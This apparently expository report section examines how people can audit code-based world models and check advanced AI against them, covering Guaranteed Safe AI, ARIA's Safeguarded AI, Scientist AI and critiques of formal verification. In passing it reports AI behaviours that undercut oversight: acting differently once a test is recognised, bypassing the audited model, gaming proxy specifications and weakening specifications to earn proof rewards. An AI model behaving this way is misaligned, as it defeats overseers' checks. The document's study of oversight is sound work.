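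The stopping rule is useful to an overseer because every executed plan also tests the model. However, the agent can also send actions directly to the game without using the model. In an earlier version of the setup, one agent appears to have downloaded material about a game from the internet. Its Python model would not have explained moves based on that material. An auditor should therefore check what share of the actions went through the plan executor.

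Programs written by newer language models still need testing. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and other models write programs for 3D scenes. Repairing technical errors made many more of the programs run but improved the structure and physics of the scenes much less.

### How long a program a person can audit

Nobody seems to have measured how long a world model can become before people miss important errors in it. A short program is easier to check, but it may be short because it leaves out most of the game it models. WorldCoder's model of Montezuma's Revenge had fewer than 100 lines, which anyone who knows Python could read in a few minutes, but it let the player fly around the map and included bullets that do not exist in the game. PoE-World's model of the same game had more than 4,000 lines and described platforms and ladders much better. Even so, it predicted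 the whole next state correctly in only 31% of test frames, compared with 10% for WorldCoder.

*Tycho* (2026) shows what a thorough audit involves. Its agent completed all seven levels of one ARC-AGI-3 game with a 1,319-line model, plus 347 lines in supporting files. The auditors then compared the model's rules with the game's 2,060 lines of source code. This was possible only because the game has source code, which most real environments lack.

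The audit also shows why a readable name needs checking. The agent's program uses the name "fuel" for the game's counter of remaining actions. The name is a reasonable guess, but the tests would have passed with any other. An auditor has to find out what changes the variable and what happens when it runs out.

An overseer may not need to follow a whole program to control it. *TRACE* (2026), which concerns programs that assign computing tasks to processors, distinguishes simulatability, which is whether an engineer can predict a program's output without running it, from auditability, which is whether an operator can find and change the parts that matter. TRACE's programs scored 4 to 5 out of 5 for auditability, and the paper argues that simulatability mostly reflects how simple a program's structure is. In a 4,000-line program for Montezuma's Revenge, an operator could search for every rule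 that mentions skulls, change one and run the planner again, even though nobody could work out the next frame by reading the code. Since several weighted rules can affect the same quantity, the operator would have to check the combined prediction as well as the edited rule.

Missing rules are harder to find than wrong ones because the code has no line for the auditor to read. If a rulebook exists, the auditor can look for the code that implements each rule. This would have exposed the missing tiebreak, as long as the rulebook included it. The amount of work then depends more on the number of rules than on the number of lines of code. Without a rulebook, the auditor has to rely on tests and on records of where predictions failed.

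## Proposals to check advanced AI against an explicit world model

A readable world model can also act as the checker for an AI system that nobody can read. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose this for systems whose failures could be catastrophic. They argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in such a system, because testers may miss a rare failure and the system may behave differently once it recognises a test. Their design adds three parts to the AI:

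- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and how uncertain those effects are.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, using the variables of the world model.
- The verifier proves that the AI's outputs meet the specification within the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that they don't.

The verifier does a similar job to VAL, which checks symbolic plans, and to the layer that checks paths in Waymo's cars. But the world model has to cover much more, because Dalrymple and colleagues want it to include every future effect of the AI that matters to the specification. People don't need to understand the AI's internal workings.

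### A heated tank

Suppose an AI controls the heater of a chemical tank that must never exceed 90°C. Each minute, the AI chooses h, the number of degrees the heater adds. The tank also loses a tenth of the difference between its temperature T and the room's 20°C, and small disturbances w change the temperature by up to 1 degree either way. The world model is

next T = T + 0.1 × (20 − T) + h + w = 0.9T + 2 + h + w

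The specification is that T stays at or below 90 at every reading. The verifier assumes the worst disturbance, w = 1, and approves h only if

0.9T + 3 + h ≤ 90

At 85°C, this allows up to 10.5 degrees of heating. If the AI proposes 12, the tank could reach 91.5°C, so the verifier rejects the proposal. It approves 10, which gives at most 89.5°C. Turning the heater off is always safe, because even a tank at 90°C then falls to 84°C or less. A tank that starts at or below 90°C therefore never exceeds it, as long as the heater switches off whenever the verifier rejects a proposal. Without the world model, the verifier could limit h but could not show that any limit keeps the tank at or below 90°C.

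Now suppose mineral scale builds up in the cooling jacket, so the tank loses only a twentieth of the difference each minute. If the tank is at 85°C, the approved 10 degrees of heating take it to between 90.75 and 92.75°C. The proof is still valid, but the world model no longer describes the tank accurately.

Engineers can prepare for this by having the world model allow any rate of loss between a twentieth and a tenth. The verifier must then use the slowest cooling in that range, and the limit at 85°C drops from 10.5 to 7.25 degrees. The guarantee then covers a scaled jacket, but the tank heats up more slowly even when the jacket is clean.

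Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple formula for cases where the world model might be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, the probability that a system with a valid proof meets its specification for n steps is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-million chance of error each minute, the guaranteed probability is 99.9% over a day but only 59% over a year. They therefore suggest approving a system for a limited period and then verifying it again. Engineers have to estimate ε from experience with the tank, because the proof does not supply it.

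They also recommend comparing the world model's predictions with events while the AI runs. At 80°C with 5 degrees of heating, the original model predicts a next reading between 78 and 80°C, while a scaled jacket gives 81 to 83°C. A reading of 82°C would reveal the fault in time for a backup controller to turn off the heater. This works for the tank because the fault shows up before any harm occurs, but it would be little help if the first sign of an error were the release of a dangerous virus.

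### What ARIA kept and what it dropped

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began funding this approach in 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed. The programme originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a checker like the one that guards the tank.

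In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He also thought ARIA would probably have chosen none of the applicants. He has since become the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann has replaced him as director.

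In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann says ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this training into software tools. She also says timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

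The tools are meant to let many AI agents write world models, specifications and proofs together, and to help people check the results. ARIA's *Funded projects* puts the programme's total budget at £59 million and lists mathematical projects that together should produce a dissertation-length definition of the necessary languages. Some of these projects have closed, but others, including one at Oxford on certifying AI agents, are still active. Ammann's plan describes goals for the end of 2027 and reports no AI system that already works behind a gatekeeper.

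Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because engineers can describe software much more exactly than they can describe people or ecosystems. In an earlier programme by the US defence research agency DARPA, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including when it ran on a helicopter with people aboard. But success with a firewall would be weak evidence that anyone can model the effects of a general-purpose AI.

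### Theories in place of a single model

Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, wants the AI itself to develop the world model. In 2025, he and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, which would explain its data with many competing theories and base its predictions on all of them, giving more weight to the more probable ones. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an early version, in which a neural network learns to estimate P(T | D), the probability of each theory T given the data D.

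For the tank, such a system might give a 95% probability to the theory that the jacket is clean and 5% to the theory that it is scaled. At 85°C, 10 degrees of heating breaks the limit only if the jacket is scaled, so the probability of harm is 5%. Seven degrees would be safe under both theories. A guardrail with a maximum allowed risk of 1% would therefore block 10 degrees of heating and allow 7. If the 82°C reading then came in, it would rule out the clean jacket and raise the probability of the scaled one to 100%.

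An overseer can check this reasoning only if the theories are readable, but a network that estimates their probabilities may never write them out. The overseer would then see the 5% estimate but not the theory behind it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest favouring theories that can be translated into ordinary language and back with little error.

LawZero, the non-profit that develops Scientist AI and where Bengio is scientific director, bases its main safety argument on training instead. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026) summarises the argument. The system learns to treat "someone claimed X" differently from "X is true", so it can explain what people write without adopting their goals. Training rewards it for how well its theories explain the data and never for the effects of its answers, so it has no incentive to make false predictions to influence people. Separate,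 auditable code carries out any actions, and a guardrail withholds answers that seem too risky.

LawZero says that, under stated conditions, this training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system, because serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many answers. It has proposed experiments to test those conditions. The argument does not cover human misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger AI agents that use the predictor. These exclusions matter because LawZero also wants to use the predictor as a guardrail for other companies' AI agents, and the guardrail would fail if it honestly underestimated the danger of even one catastrophic plan.

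### Proofs about Mars landers and DNA

Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that mathematical proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs would not make the landing software fail, but they had no such guarantee for the landing itself, or even against a faulty transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. By that estimate, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

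Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, they note, and they propose extending the proofs to chips and sensors. More broadly, they argue that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least puts them in writing, where a regulator can challenge them. This is a good argument for having a world model, but the resulting guarantee still depends on those assumptions being true.

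They also argue that accurate models must be possible if AI can become dangerous, because a dangerous AI would need to predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans. At most, this shows that some system could make those predictions. MuZero plans very well with a hidden state that nobody designed to be readable, so a capable AI's knowledge of the world may be of no use to a human auditor.

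The dispute is sharpest over machines that make DNA to order. Dickson says that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, the leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likewise considers the necessary biology far beyond present science. A reader of Dickson's essay replied that nobody had proposed proving new viruses harmless, and that engineers would only have to prove that a machine will not make certain known pathogens.

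The 2024 proposal includes both tasks. The narrow one is realistic because it mostly involves software that compares an order with a list, though a list of known pathogens doesn't protect against new ones. The broader one requires an AI to verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson's objection applies to this broader task.

### Defining harm

The tank's specification is a single number, but "Never give harmful advice" is much harder to formalise, because the harm depends on what people do with the advice and people disagree about borderline cases. Dickson points out that even a real photograph can mislead out of context, so a test for authenticity would not detect all misinformation.

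Developers could use something measurable in place of harm, such as the number of reported injuries. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a substitute may match real harm in ordinary conditions but stop matching it when a powerful AI searches for plans that satisfy it. For example, a plan might lower the number of reported injuries by making injuries harder to report.

Because harm is hard to define, these proposals mainly specify something narrower or stricter. Engineers can require a self-driving car to avoid collisions even if they cannot define what it means to recognise every object correctly. The proposals also call for specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by going further. Tanks at 60°C and 85°C, for example, both fully meet the temperature limit. This removes one incentive to go to extremes, but the AI still has its own task. If that task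 is to heat the tank quickly and the specification doesn't mention pressure, the AI may choose a plan that keeps the temperature within the limit but bursts the tank.

### A model that people can still read

A world model that includes everything relevant to safety could be too large for people to inspect. PoE-World's model of a single Atari game had more than 4,000 lines. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model can be much simpler than the AI it checks, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. People would not have to read the proof, since a small program can check it.

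They concede that a model of human behaviour may not be both readable and accurate. They propose leaving people's choices open and requiring safety for every choice the model allows. A rule that pedestrians may move in any direction at up to 3 m/s takes one line, but it greatly restricts how a car can drive. A car travelling at 10 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² takes about 1.7 seconds to stop, in which time a pedestrian could cover 5 metres. The verifier would reject this speed whenever someone stood on the pavement just ahead. A more accurate model would let the car drive normally but would need many more rules about how people behave, any of which could be wrong.

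Some researchers would rather make the general AI itself readable. They propose building it from modules with known functions that store and process knowledge in a form people can follow, such as a graph. Developers would begin with a small system and expand it in steps, predicting what each version would learn before training it. If a prediction failed, they would improve their understanding before going further. This could reveal a loss of meaning early. But the proposal is still a research plan, and its supporters accept that practical obstacles may prevent a full version. If Dalrymple and colleagues are right about chess, a readable AI would also be harder to build than a readable world model.

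### Cheaper proofs and unchecked rivals

A company that verifies its AI has to pay for the world model, the specification and the proofs, and accept the limits they impose, while a competitor can skip all of this. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but thinks people who rely on such software instead of general-purpose AI will be unable to compete. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost to fall because developers could reuse specifications and verification methods for each new system. ARIA's retreat from its gatekeeper goal suggests that the prospect of lower costs has not been enough to bring about an agreement.

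The proofs themselves now take much less time to write. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Staff at Axiom directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. According to 韩's *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (2026), before AI could help, 15 people had needed six years to write a computer-checked proof of one part of this result, the Feit–Thompson theorem.

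A program called Lean checked every step of the proof, so nobody has to read its 43.1 million lines to trust it. The work also uncovered 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments that the team had to resolve. Similar methods now work on some practical software. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that an AI agent from the company Harmonic fixed bugs in a library for arithmetic with very large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original.

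These results weaken the objection that proofs take too much work, but they do little to show that anyone can write a correct world model. Mathematicians define a finite simple group, so the definition cannot turn out to be wrong in the way that a description of a cooling jacket can. The tank's proof was already only a few lines long, and making it easier to produce would not reveal the scale. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, who has also proposed provably safe AI, correctly predicted that AI would become much better at mathematics, but Dickson's doubts were mainly about the world models.

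AI can help with the models too, for example by suggesting missing rules or finding cases where two specifications disagree. However, an agent rewarded for completed proofs can make its work easier by weakening the world model or the specification, much as language models rewarded for solvable planning tasks often weakened the goals. Developers can reduce this risk by having different people or systems write the specification and the proof. Ammann expects human attention to shift to specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, and ARIA is funding tools that show reviewers unusual cases and hidden assumptions. People would still have to check those assumptions against the real system, for example by inspecting the tank's cooling jacket if the model assumes it is clean.
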